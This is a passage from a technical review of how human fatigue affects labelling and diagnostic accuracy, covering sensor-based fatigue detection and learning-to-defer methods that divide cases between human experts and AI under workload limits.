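Jung and colleagues also tested how well the methods recovered the true relevance of the pages. The workers' own labels were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for labels based on running accuracy and 79% for labels based on the new model. The improvement is probably overstated, because both methods could skip uncertain labels, whereas the 59% seems to include every label.

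The comparison method was also easy to beat. It used accuracy over a worker's whole history, which changes more slowly as labels accumulate, so accuracy over the last 10 or 20 labels would have been a fairer comparison. The model may also have detected differences in query difficulty rather than changes in the worker. If people judged several pages in a row for the same difficult query, their errors would cluster even without fatigue or learning.

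The model also moves forward one step per label, whether the last label was two seconds or two days ago. It therefore cannot separate changes in accuracy due to the number of labels completed from changes due to the passage of time, and an overnight rest would count as a single step.

### Check questions and agreement

These updates require knowing whether recent answers were right. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease considered using a small supply of known answers entirely for initial training or keeping some for periodic updates. If a worker tires later, initial training alone cannot reveal the change.

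Crowdsourcing companies often mix check questions, whose answers they know, into ordinary work. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) put three check questions in each 58-question task, which took about four minutes. They prepared 11,290 check questions so that workers could not memorise them. At three check questions every four minutes, the tired worker in the two-state example would take about nine minutes on average to get two wrong.

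Hata and colleagues made their check questions obvious to avoid penalising workers for reasonable differences of opinion. One paired the phrase "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Such questions can catch lapses of attention, but a worker who has become worse at difficult distinctions may still answer them all correctly. This could explain why Mou and colleagues found nine people who labelled images for the CIFAR-10H dataset and passed its attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than ten points during the session.

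A system can track a worker's accuracy without known answers by comparing the worker's labels with those of other workers. Suppose the worker in the two-state example labels the same yes-or-no items as three colleagues who are each right 90% of the time and err independently. The majority of the three is right 97% of the time. Two disagreements with that majority raise the chance that the worker is tired from 10% to 66%, while two errors on items with known answers raise it to 80%. If the colleagues are each right only 70% of the time, two disagreements raise it to 22%.

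Comparing workers' answers with those of their colleagues can mislead when the colleagues make the same mistakes. Three novices who share a misconception will outvote the only expert, and the comparison will count the expert's correct answer as an error. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) developed a method for combining labels from several experts and found that it worked better than majority voting. Shared fatigue causes a similar problem, and could affect two mammogram readers who go through a batch in the same order. Agreement is even less informative when people rank a language model's answers by preference, since two attentive people can disagree without either being wrong.

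### Stability over months

Hata and colleagues found no decline in accuracy among long-term crowd workers, though they had expected one. They analysed three kinds of work on Mechanical Turk over periods of three to nine months. For workers who completed at least 100 tasks, the table shows average accuracy at the start and end of their time on the job.

| Work | Number of workers | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
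| Describing parts of images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy changed by about 3 points on average, with some improving and others getting worse. Workers who checked questions also became about 25% faster. Hata and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the majority answer, which matched their own judgement on 98.2% of 1,000 sampled items. When new workers judged 15,000 items again six months later, the majority answer was the same for 99.3% of the items.

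The quality of the work did decline slightly in a way that accuracy does not measure. Workers' descriptions became more repetitive, and about 7% of those describing images resorted to stock phrases that would fit almost any picture.

A worker's accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points. Assuming that every worker had average accuracy gave an error of 6.9 points. Treating accuracy as fixed is therefore reasonable when choosing which workers to hire.

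These results are much less informative about a single session, because the study compared the beginning and end of weeks or months of work. A worker who tired every afternoon and recovered every morning would look stable. Yin and Chen's *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions* starts from the view that quality can change within a session because of learning, boredom and payments. If a filter does not account for a bonus, it could misclassify the resulting extra effort as recovery from fatigue.

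### Workers who leave and workers who take breaks

Crowd workers can stop whenever they like, and Hata and colleagues think this may explain why they found no fatigue. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, they required some to get 96% of recent check questions right and others only 70%. Accuracy was about the same in every group, at 93% to 95%. But of the 267 workers who faced the 96% requirement and could see their rating, 200 stopped once it fell below the limit. Almost all the workers who could see their rating but needed only 70% carried on.

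If workers leave when their accuracy drops, the records will understate the decline. The same could be true of records for mammogram readers who were free to take breaks. Suppose 100 people start at 90% accuracy, and after an hour half of them have fallen to 70%. If everyone stayed, average accuracy would be 80%. If 40 of the 50 tired workers left, the average among the remaining 60 would be 86.7%, so the records would show a drop of 3.3 percentage points instead of 10.

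An analyst can partly correct for dropout by giving extra weight to people who stayed but resembled those who left. This requires predicting who will stop. *Why Stop Now?* describes statistical models that do this for volunteers on Galaxy Zoo, an online project in which the public classifies galaxies.

Short breaks may keep crowd workers from quitting. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, tested brief pauses during long runs of tasks on Mechanical Turk. Workers given these pauses were more likely to continue when the work lasted for hours, and they seemed more engaged. Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015), in *And Now for Something Completely Different*, studied a related idea, "micro-diversions", which interrupt repetitive work with something else.

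Breaks could lower average accuracy by keeping tired workers who would otherwise quit, even if the breaks make no one less accurate. In the example above, if breaks persuaded all 50 tired workers to stay and raised their accuracy from 70% to 75%, the average for everyone still working would be 82.5%, lower than the 86.7% without breaks. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to assign breaks at random and pay both groups to complete the same number of tasks.

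## Detecting fatigue from eyes, timing and body signals

Check questions and comparisons with colleagues reveal a decline only after someone has started making mistakes, and they take a long time to reveal it when mistakes are rare. At the miss rate in the English screening data, a reader who examines 5,000 women's mammograms a year misses only about 14 cancers. A camera or a watch can take thousands of measurements an hour and might give an earlier warning, if those measurements are related to mistakes.

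### What the sensors measure

As people become sleepy, their eyelids droop, their blinks last longer and their pupils shrink and fluctuate. Their saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make from one point to another, also slow down. *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection* (Song, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often assess drowsiness from blinks and from PERCLOS, the share of time that the eyes are mostly closed. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton list separate tests for eye strain, including one of how well the two eyes turn towards the same point.

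A workstation can record the time spent on each case and the gaps between keystrokes without extra equipment. Tired people may work more slowly, or less evenly because lapses of attention leave occasional long gaps. Heart sensors measure how much the time between beats varies, which depends on the nerves that also regulate alertness and effort. A wristwatch estimates this variation from blood flow, less directly than electrodes on the chest. A cap that shines near-infrared light through the skull can measure brain activity in someone sitting at a desk.

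All these signals also change for reasons other than fatigue. Pupils respond to screen brightness, caffeine affects the heart, and a difficult scan slows readers down. In *Radiology AI Lab*, four people read 32 CT scans with and without AI annotations, and nearly all their eye measurements changed with the annotations. A hospital that introduced AI support might therefore have to recalibrate its fatigue detector.

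Most of these sensors could miss the prevalence effect. A reader who demands more evidence because cancers are rare may be wide awake, with normal eyelid movement and a normal heartbeat.

### The psychomotor vigilance task

The usual reference test for sleepiness is the psychomotor vigilance task. A person watches a screen for three to ten minutes and presses a button as soon as each signal appears. The signals come at unpredictable intervals. The main score is the number of very slow responses, called lapses. *The Association between Working Hours with Vigilance and Executive Function*, a study of intensive care nurses, calls the task the gold standard for measuring vigilance because it is so sensitive to lost sleep.

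Scores on the psychomotor vigilance test are hard to compare across studies. Both *Sleepiness and attention in sleep-clinic patients and their associations with apnea severity* and *Bright environmental light improves the sleepiness of nightshift ICU nurses* used a three-minute version, but the first counted responses slower than 355 milliseconds as lapses and the second set the threshold at 500. In *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023), air ambulance crew members tested themselves at different points in their duty schedule and failed if they made 12 errors, counting both lapses and presses before the signal.

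Quick reactions may matter less to radiologists because their images stay on the screen. Flink and colleagues gave 23 radiology residents six cognitive tests after day and night shifts. After night shifts, the residents reacted more slowly on one test and gave fewer correct answers on a test of reasoning. But their scores did not change significantly on a test of finding a target letter in a cluster of letters, which was the test most like reading a scan. The researchers did not measure errors on real scans.

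### Testing detectors on new people

Some fatigue detectors predict something that software can already record directly. *AI-based analysis of radiologist's eye movements for fatigue estimation* (Pershin, Kholiavchenko and colleagues, 2022), a pilot with one radiologist, found a correlation of 0.82 between gaze patterns and fatigue, which it measured by the number of X-rays the radiologist had read. Software can count those X-rays without an eye tracker.

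Song and colleagues recorded eye movements and heartbeats from 34 instructors and trainees in a simulated air traffic control tower. After each scenario, participants rated their fatigue from 1 to 7. The researchers cut the recordings into five-second windows and labelled every window from a scenario as tired if the rating was 5 or more, or alert if it was 3 or less. About a third of the 7,766 windows counted as tired.

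When Song and colleagues divided the windows at random between training and testing, the detector classified 85% correctly and found 83% of the tired ones. But neighbouring windows overlapped by three seconds, so many test windows contained data the detector had been trained on. The researchers then tested the detector on each participant after training it on all the others. Accuracy fell to 71%, compared with 66% for labelling every window alert.

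The share of tired windows the detector found fell to an average of 23% in new people, though this may be too low. The average was 67% among people who had any tired windows, with results ranging from 0% to nearly 100%. The lower figure probably counts everyone else as zero, which would mean that about two-thirds of participants had no tired windows. In that case, the detector could have done well in the random test by recognising whose heartbeat it was.

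Adding 30% of the new person's own data to the training data raised the average from 23% to 40%. The researchers chose that 30% at random, so its windows again overlapped with the test windows. A fairer test would calibrate the detector on the start of a person's shift and evaluate it on the rest. Song and colleagues conclude that their detector is not ready to use as a stand-alone alarm.

Liu, Ma and colleagues, in *Applying a Smartwatch to Predict Work-related Fatigue for Emergency Healthcare Professionals*, studied 110 emergency staff in Taiwan over 1,542 shifts. Staff completed a fatigue questionnaire, scored from 20 to 100, before and after each shift. A shift counted as fatiguing if the score changed by more than about 36 points, which happened in 5.5% of shifts. The researchers trained a model on the earlier 70% of the records and tested it on the later 30%.

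Of the 463 test shifts, 28 were fatiguing. The model flagged 16 shifts, 11 of them correctly, and missed 17 fatiguing shifts. A version for nurses under 35 found 15 of 19 fatiguing shifts, but 20 of its 35 alarms were false. These results may be optimistic, because Liu and colleagues chose the best models by their performance on the test records. They also split the records by date, so many of the same people probably appeared in both the training and test records. The results therefore don't show how well the watch would work for a new nurse.

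### Whether the signals predict errors

Both detectors learned to predict how tired people said they were, which may be a poor guide to how accurately those people work. Self-reports can also be hard to interpret. Flink and colleagues report in their results that residents felt sleepier after day shifts, but in their discussion that sleepiness was greater during night work. *Assessment of Physician Sleep and Wellness, Burnout, and Clinically Significant Medical Errors* found that physicians with very high sleep-related impairment had 2.9 times the odds of self-reporting a serious error, or about twice the odds after adjustment for burnout. However, physicians who felt exhausted may have remembered or admitted more of their errors.

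In 2019, Taylor-Phillips and Stinton found very little research linking fatigue measures to radiologists' detection or error rates. Newer studies have linked gaze and brain activity to errors, but not yet to errors caused by fatigue.

In *Longitudinal anatomical attention maps for recognizing diagnostic errors from radiologists’ eye movements*, Anikina, Ibragimova and colleagues recorded the gaze of four radiologists who each read 1,000 chest X-rays. Their software predicted which readings were wrong with an area under the curve of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler model that used only gaze scored 0.69. The full model also analysed the X-ray, so some of its accuracy may come from identifying images that are difficult for everyone.

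Anikina and colleagues tested the software on new images but not new radiologists. The training data contained nearly four readings per image, so all four radiologists must have contributed to it. The researchers also tried to minimise fatigue, for example by excluding anyone who had just worked a night shift. Their results suggest that gaze can help identify doubtful readings, whatever the cause.

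Wrong readings tended to involve more eye movements, and readings with many switches between the two lungs had 2.5 times the odds of being wrong. Long searches also accompanied poorer accuracy after night shifts in the experiment by Hanna and colleagues. But *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* describes one study in which accuracy improved when people looked longer at the abnormal part of a heart trace, and another in which shorter readings were more accurate. English mammogram readers sped up during a session while recalling fewer healthy women. A detector that treated faster reading as fatigue would flag those readers when their specificity was highest.

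Bruno, Krupinski and colleagues (2026), in *Neurocognitive Mechanism of Perceptual Errors in Radiologists*, used brain activity to look for brief lapses. One brain network is usually active when people are absorbed in their own thoughts, and another when they attend to the outside world. The researchers call moments when both are active an "error-prone state". Six radiologists searched for a letter T among Ls in a brain scanner. They missed about 11% of targets normally and 30% in this state (odds ratio 3.6, 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 9.4).

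The radiologists spent 29% of the search task in the error-prone state. If the same miss rates applied to real scans, rechecking only the 29% of cases read in that state would catch about 53% of the misses. This would be more practical than rerouting the next case, because an episode may end before the system can react. But Bruno and colleagues have not shown that the method works in practice. They had nine radiologists wear a light-sensor cap during ordinary work and found that they spent 23.5% of their time in the state, but did not check whether errors were more common then.

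The timing of the episodes is also unclear. For an earlier experiment, Bruno and colleagues report about 8.5 episodes per 15 minutes, most lasting two to four seconds. That would take up less than 4% of the session, but they also report that participants spent 24% to 35% of it in the state. They distinguish the state from fatigue, and they scheduled that experiment between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m. to limit the effects of a long day.

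A stronger study would test whether a sensor predicts errors better than a simple record of hours worked, recent sleep and cases read. It would need real clinical errors and radiologists who were not in the training data. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton proposed giving several simple fatigue tests to the same large group of radiologists and comparing the results with their error rates.

### What a deferral rule should do with an alarm

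Even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms when impairment is uncommon. Suppose people are impaired in 100 of 1,000 sessions, and the detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It flags 80 of the impaired sessions and 180 of the 900 normal ones, so only 80 of its 260 alarms, or 31%, are correct.

A deferral rule should therefore treat an alarm as uncertain evidence that the worker is tired. The next table uses the worker from the earlier tracking example, who is right 95% of the time when fresh and 70% when tired.

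| Detector result | Chance the person is impaired | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 10% | 92.5% |
| Alarm | 31% | 87.3% |
| No alarm | 3% | 94.3% |

If the AI is right 85% of the time, the system should keep sending cases to this person even after an alarm. Treating every alarm as correct and switching to the AI would lower accuracy on those cases by about 2.3 percentage points.

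If the two alarms were independent, a second alarm would raise the chance of impairment to 64% and lower expected accuracy to 79%, which would justify switching to the AI. But someone with naturally heavy eyelids may trigger the detector all day, so the second alarm may add almost no information. Comparing each person's measurements with those taken when they were rested would reduce this problem.

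The starting probability should also depend on the situation. If half of all readers are impaired at the end of a night shift, 80% of alarms at that hour are correct. If only 2% are impaired at the start of a morning shift, fewer than 8% of alarms are correct. But a designer has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Liu and colleagues' smartwatch model already used the shift's start time, so a rule that also adjusted for it would exaggerate the risk.

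Most alarms in the example are false, so the first response should cause little disruption, such as offering a short break, holding back non-urgent cases or asking for a second reading. Over 1,000 sessions, offering a ten-minute break after every alarm would mean 180 unnecessary breaks, which a hospital might accept. Sending a fit radiologist home each time would be much more disruptive and would add to colleagues' workload. A break is also a poor remedy for fatigue caused by lost sleep, so the response should depend on how long the person has been awake.

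### Monitoring people at work

The volunteers in these studies had protections that employees might lack. Participants in the study by Bruno and colleagues could withdraw at any time and ask to see their own data. Flink and colleagues removed the residents' identities and analysed their results as a group. Liu and colleagues obtained written consent but did not let participants take off the watch at work.

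A deferral system cannot use anonymous data, because it has to know whose cases to redirect. Song and colleagues say that practical use would also require baseline measurements from each person and regular recalibration, so an employer might hold years of data on an employee's eyes and heart. Employees may find it harder than research volunteers to refuse monitoring.

Monitoring could also affect some groups more than others. Bruno and colleagues found that younger radiologists spent more of their working time in the error-prone state. A manager who used this measure to assign work would restrict younger radiologists more often, without evidence that they made more mistakes in the clinic.

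Taylor-Phillips and Stinton argue that measures against fatigue should help radiologists manage it themselves rather than impose rules from above. A hospital could do this by showing the alarm only to the reader, who would decide whether to pause, and telling the deferral system only that the reader was unavailable. If the hospital used alarms to set pay or shifts, staff would have a reason to hide their tiredness. They might then understate it on the questionnaires that developers use to train the detector, which would make the detector less accurate.

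## Assigning tasks to operators and analysts with limited capacity

A system can control how much work a person receives rather than wait for signs of fatigue. Engineers studied this around 2010 for people who supervise drones or watch security-camera feeds, where new tasks arrive whether or not the operator is ready. More recent deferral methods control how many cases each fraud analyst or pathologist receives.

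### Making tasks wait while the operator rests

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, modelled an operator whose speed depends on how busy they have recently been. Their measure of this is utilisation, x, which lies between 0 and 1 and changes over time:

dx/dt = (b − x) ÷ τ

Here b is 1 while the operator works and 0 while they rest, so x rises towards 1 during work and falls towards 0 during rest. The constant τ determines how quickly x changes. If τ is 30 minutes and a fully rested operator works without stopping, x reaches 0.63 after half an hour and 0.86 after an hour.

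The time an operator needs for a task, S(x), depends on x, the operator's utilisation when the task begins. Savla and Frazzoli considered a U-shaped curve, where operators are slow when they have had little to do, fastest at a moderate load and slow again when overworked. Their policy releases the next task only if the operator is free and x is at or below a threshold. Otherwise the task waits, but the system never drops it.

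To set the threshold, a designer works out how long the operator takes to finish one task and then rest until x returns to its starting value. Rearranged, Savla and Frazzoli's equation for this cycle is:

T(x) = τ ln[1 + (e^(S(x)/τ) − 1) ÷ x]

The best threshold is the one that gives the shortest cycle. Savla and Frazzoli proved that if tasks arrive faster than one per shortest cycle, the queue grows forever under any release policy. At any slower rate, the threshold policy keeps the queue within a limit.

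For example, suppose τ is 30 minutes and S(x) is 2.4 + 10(x − 0.5)² minutes. The shortest cycle starts at x = 0.69 and has about 2 minutes 46 seconds of work and 70 seconds of rest, so the operator can complete 15.3 tasks an hour. An operator who never rests ends up with x close to 1, takes 4.9 minutes per task and completes only 12.2 an hour.

The next table follows an operator who starts at x = 0.57 with ten tasks already waiting, while 14 more arrive every hour.

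| Time | Tasks waiting, with threshold | Tasks waiting, no rests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 7 | 6 |
| 3 hours | 5 | 9 |
| 7 hours | 0 | 16 |

Working without rests clears more of the backlog in the first hour, so a supervisor who looked only at that hour would choose the wrong policy.

The proof assumes that tasks are identical and arrive at regular intervals. A 2019 survey, *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, describes a later version that allows tasks of different sizes, and related work in which a threshold also gives the highest throughput. None of these models includes a loss of accuracy when the operator is busy.

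### How good the evidence for the curve is

The U-shaped service time curve is an upside-down version of the Yerkes–Dodson law, which holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines. The law comes from a 1908 experiment on how quickly mice learned a habit under electric shocks of different strengths, which is very different from a trained person supervising drones. Savla and Frazzoli also cite their own 2008 experiment with human operators, in which service time followed a U-shaped curve, but they describe their model as only "loosely inspired" by human performance. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) also bases the shape of its curve on the Yerkes–Dodson law.

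Arousal differs from utilisation, since an operator can be busy and calm, or idle and anxious. A U-shaped curve could also come from two separate processes, warming up at the start of a session and tiring towards the end. The underload account of vigilance partly supports the low-load side of the curve, but the field evidence for that account, such as York and colleagues' study of ankle X-rays, is weak.

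Some field evidence contradicts the idea that people slow down under high load. Mammogram readers in England and airport screeners both sped up during long sessions. Radiologists did slow down after night shifts, but they were short of sleep.

The threshold policy depends only on how service time changes at high load, because the best threshold always lies where service time is rising. If operators do not slow down enough when busy, the best threshold is 1 and compulsory rests achieve nothing. An employer should therefore check for this slowing before making operators rest, and should also check accuracy, because operators may keep up their speed by examining each task less carefully.

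### When a longer queue costs accuracy

Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, studied how an operator should divide limited time among camera feeds. They assumed that the chance of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve, staying low at first, then rising steeply and finally levelling off. Their example uses this curve, with t in seconds:

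f(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5 − t))

An operator who splits 30 seconds equally among ten feeds has 3 seconds for each and would get almost nothing right. Srivastava and colleagues showed that the best plan is to drop some tasks and divide the time equally among the rest. In the last column of the table, an AI that is right 85% of the time handles the tasks the operator drops.

| Feeds the operator examines | Seconds each | Chance of being right | Expected correct, rest dropped | Expected correct, AI answers the rest |
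|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 73% | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 92% | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 15 | 100% | 2.0 | 8.8 |

An operator does best with four feeds if the rest go unanswered (3.70 correct answers, compared with 3.66 for five). If the AI handles the rest, the best number falls to three, because each extra feed the operator takes must add more correct answers than the AI would have given on that feed.

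Srivastava and colleagues then replaced the deadline with a penalty, c, for every second that each task waits. The operator should stop working on a task when another second would add less to the chance of a correct answer than it costs in delay:

f′(t) = c × number of tasks still waiting, including this one

Under this rule, with ten tasks and c = 0.02, the operator skips the first four. The operator spends 6.8 seconds on the fifth, with an 86% chance of answering correctly, and 8.9 seconds on the last, with a 98% chance. Only the length of the queue changes between tasks, since the operator's ability is constant. As the queue grows, the time per task falls to a minimum useful amount, and if the queue is longer still, the operator should skip the task.

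The curve describes how often the operator reports a target that is present, and the model does not penalize wrong answers such as false alarms. An operator who said yes to every feed without looking would therefore find every target. The method also requires knowing the curve and the arrival rate in advance, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge.

In Savla and Frazzoli's model, a heavy load makes the operator slower but no less accurate, and rest restores their speed. In Srivastava and colleagues' model, a long queue makes the operator less accurate by leaving less time per task, and accuracy recovers as soon as the queue shortens, even without rest. An employer could tell these effects apart by checking whether tasks take longer after a busy hour or whether errors rise with the number of tasks waiting. Both effects could occur at once. Airport screeners' hit rates fell late in a session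 only when images came quickly, which suggests that pace and time on task can combine. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* combines the two ideas by recommending how thoroughly to examine each task, given the operator's state and the cost of keeping other tasks waiting.

### Dividing fraud alerts among analysts

Banks often use software to flag suspicious applications, which analysts then accept or reject. An ordinary deferral rule sends each case to whoever is most likely to be right, so an analyst who is best at everything gets every case. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) proposed DeCCaF, a method that keeps each analyst's caseload within a set limit. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software.

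DeCCaF first trains a classifier to estimate the chance that an application is fraudulent. It then trains a single model of the whole team, which uses the details of a case and the identity of an analyst to estimate the chance that the analyst would decide the case correctly. This training requires only one analyst's answer per case, which is what a bank's records normally contain, whereas earlier methods usually required every analyst's answer to every training case.

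Finally, a standard optimisation program divides up a whole batch of cases, such as a day's alerts. It looks for the assignment that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ P(decision-maker j is right on case i) × A[i, j]

A[i, j] is 1 if decision-maker j (an analyst or the AI) gets case i, and 0 otherwise. Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker. The capacity table H[b, j] gives the number of cases analyst j receives in batch b, which can vary between batches.

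Assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time, because the best analyst's time is limited. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, can each take one case. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first case and 90% on the second, while Ben has 90% and 60%. If each case goes in order to the best available analyst, Ana gets the first and Ben the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Giving Ben the first and Ana the second raises this to 1.80. But planning a batch requires waiting for its cases to arrive, which may be acceptable for account applications but not for emergency scans.

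Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million artificial bank-account applications modelled on real ones. Of the artificial applications, 1.1% were fraudulent. They simulated teams of nine analysts and gave each analyst, and the AI, about a tenth of the alerts. The six test scenarios combined two alert rates with three assumptions about how much worse a missed fraud is than a false alarm. In the main setting, a missed fraud counted as about 17.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

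With that setting and the lower alert rate, the cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1, was 4.6 when the AI decided alone, 4.0 when the alerts were divided at random, 3.6 with an older deferral method that gave each case to the highest-rated analyst who still had room, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost by an average of 8.4% across all six scenarios. Judging by the published costs, this appears to be relative to the older deferral method, and the reduction relative to random assignment would be about 13%.

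DeCCaF performed significantly better than the older method in five scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms mattered least and the alert rate was lower, it did not clearly beat even random assignment. Its estimates of which decisions an analyst would get right were no better than chance in that scenario, so they were little help in assigning cases.

Because the analysts were simulated, the test shows that the method can learn the kinds of error patterns the researchers built in. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and the software's fraud score, but not on how many cases the analyst had already reviewed. Alves and colleagues note that people's behaviour may change over time, and suggest sending each analyst some randomly chosen cases. These would provide fresh training data and a fair measure of performance, because a system that gives the hardest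 cases to the best analyst will make that analyst look worse.

### FiFAR's fifty artificial analysts

*FiFAR* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2023) had earlier introduced a dataset for testing such methods on larger teams. It adds the decisions of 50 simulated analysts to the same million applications. Some analysts follow the software's score closely, some use few details of the application, and some are more likely to reject older customers unfairly. The dataset's 300 test scenarios specify how many cases each analyst can handle per batch and which analysts are absent.

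Matching cases to individual analysts did not always help. In the first scenarios listed in the results, people could review 20% of each batch of 250 cases. The loss was about 918 with the AI alone. A version of rejection learning, which passes on the cases the AI is least sure of, reduced it to about 753, while a more elaborate version that assigned cases greedily reduced it only to about 780.

FiFAR models analysts' absences but not their fatigue. Its analysts are meant to be inconsistent, as real people are, and it cites a 2011 study of judges by Danziger and colleagues, which reported that favourable rulings became rarer as a session went on and more common again after a break. However, FiFAR makes this inconsistency purely random, so a method that tracked how far an analyst was into a session would gain nothing on this dataset.

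### Controlling each expert's share

Some methods limit the proportion of cases each expert receives instead of the number. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, set a minimum and maximum share for each expert and the AI. During training, their method estimates which decision-maker should handle each case, then adjusts those estimates just enough to bring the average shares within the limits. Like DeCCaF, it can learn from records in which many experts' answers are missing.

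Nguyen and colleagues compared unlimited with nearly equal shares on a set of tissue images labelled by three pathologists.

| Decision-maker | Accuracy alone | Share without limits | Share when balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 91% | 17% | 26% |
| Pathologist 2 | 87% | 12% | 23% |
| Pathologist 3 | 99% | 46% | 26% |
| AI | 82% | 25% | 24% |
| Whole system | | 97.42% correct | 96.35% correct |

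Balancing the work lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But the experiment used labels the pathologists had already given, so the third pathologist stayed 99% accurate even with 75% more work. If the extra cases had lowered that pathologist's accuracy by 2.3 points, to 96.7%, the advantage of leaving shares unlimited would have disappeared. Nguyen and colleagues raise this risk and recommend sharing the work evenly, but leave modelling fatigue to future work.

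Balancing the workload improved accuracy on another dataset, in which eight people of similar skill had labelled images of mouse bone. Without workload limits, the system favoured the person who had done best in the training data, who did not do equally well on the test images. Spreading the work can therefore protect against errors in the accuracy estimates, even if nobody gets tired.

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, control only the AI's share. Their system, CL2DC, can let the AI decide alone, pass the case to one expert, or combine the AI's answer with one expert's. Training adds a penalty proportional to:

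[max(0, target coverage − AI's average share)]²

If the target is 60% and the AI handles 50%, the penalty is 0.01, and its weight grows as training continues. The penalty is zero once the AI reaches the target. CL2DC was more accurate than the competing methods at the same coverage on all six datasets. But it doesn't limit how many cases each expert receives, and on the tissue images it learned to prefer the pathologist who was almost always right. A hospital could therefore meet its target for the team and still overload that pathologist.

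Assigning an analyst a fixed share of the cases also doesn't limit their workload on a busy day. An analyst with a tenth of the work gets 30 cases when 300 arrive and 60 when 600 arrive, whereas a cap of 40 would reduce the 60 to 40. Cases above the cap must wait or go to a colleague or the AI. Shifting them to colleagues can cancel the benefit, as may have happened when hospitals shortened residents' shifts without hiring more doctors.

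### What a cap leaves out

A cap prevents an extreme workload, but DeCCaF assumes an analyst is equally accurate on the first and last cases within it. For example, an analyst with a cap of 60 cases a day might start at 96% accuracy and fall steadily to 84%, while an AI is right 88% of the time. The analyst averages 90%, so a system that assumes constant accuracy assigns them all 60 cases. The AI would do better on the last 20, where the analyst averages 86%, but giving it those cases would add only 0.4 correct decisions a day.

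The order of the cases could matter more. If ten of the 60 involve very large sums, the analyst will make an average of 0.5 errors on those ten when they come first and 1.5 when they come last, although the total number of errors is six in either case.

A daily cap also counts easy and hard cases the same. Archsmith and colleagues (2021) found that when baseball umpires put more effort into earlier decisions, they made more errors on later ones. The effect did not last past the break at the end of an inning. If fraud analysts are similar, 10 difficult cases in a row could tire them more than 20 simple ones, and a break could restore some of their accuracy. A daily cap doesn't account for breaks either, and it would let an analyst receive all 60 cases in two hours.

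These omissions do little harm if the expert is still more accurate than the AI when they reach the cap and the cases are about equally important, because a more detailed model of fatigue would send the same cases to the same person. A cap also works well when accuracy holds steady and then drops sharply, as it did among the radiology residents whose major errors more than doubled in the last two hours of a 12-hour night shift. Stopping just before the drop avoids most of the extra errors. A cap may be the only practical choice where errors are too rare to measure how an individual's accuracy changes.

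A cap on cases does little to prevent errors caused by lack of sleep, and it is inadequate if an analyst's accuracy falls well below the AI's long before the analyst reaches the cap. DeCCaF could handle some of these situations with small changes. An employer could enter lower numbers in the capacity table for the last batches of a shift, and developers could add the time of day as an input to the model of each analyst's errors.

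That would be enough if accuracy changed with clock time. If it changed with the number of cases a person had handled, the program could no longer add up fixed probabilities and would have to plan the sequence of cases, using a curve that relates accuracy to that number.

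## A deferral system that counts the expert's cases

FALCON, which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues published in April 2026, uses such a curve to plan a session. It assumes that each case an expert handles changes their accuracy on the next. All the experts in its training and tests are simulated, so the results show how well the system deals with the fatigue its designers programmed, not whether people tire that way.

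### The fatigue curve

In the simulator, an expert's accuracy, w, depends only on ρ, the number of cases they have handled so far in the session. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. The simulator creates a new expert for each session by choosing six numbers at random. The table gives their ranges for two of the four image collections that Zhang and colleagues used, Cifar100 (photographs of 100 kinds of object) and Chaoyang (images of colon tissue in four categories).

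| Parameter | Meaning | Cifar100 | Chaoyang |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | Accuracy at the start | 70–90% | 80–90% |
| w_peak | Highest accuracy | 80–100% | 90–100% |
| w_base | Lowest accuracy | 40–50% | 60–70% |
| ρ̂ | Workload at the peak, as a share of the session | 2.5–10% | 2.5–10% |
| ρ̄ | Workload at the middle of the decline, as a share of the session | 25–50% | 25–50% |
| k | Steepness of the decline | 0.05–0.1 | 0.05–0.1 |

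A standard formula for an S-shaped decline is:

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) ÷ (1 + e^(k(ρ − m)))

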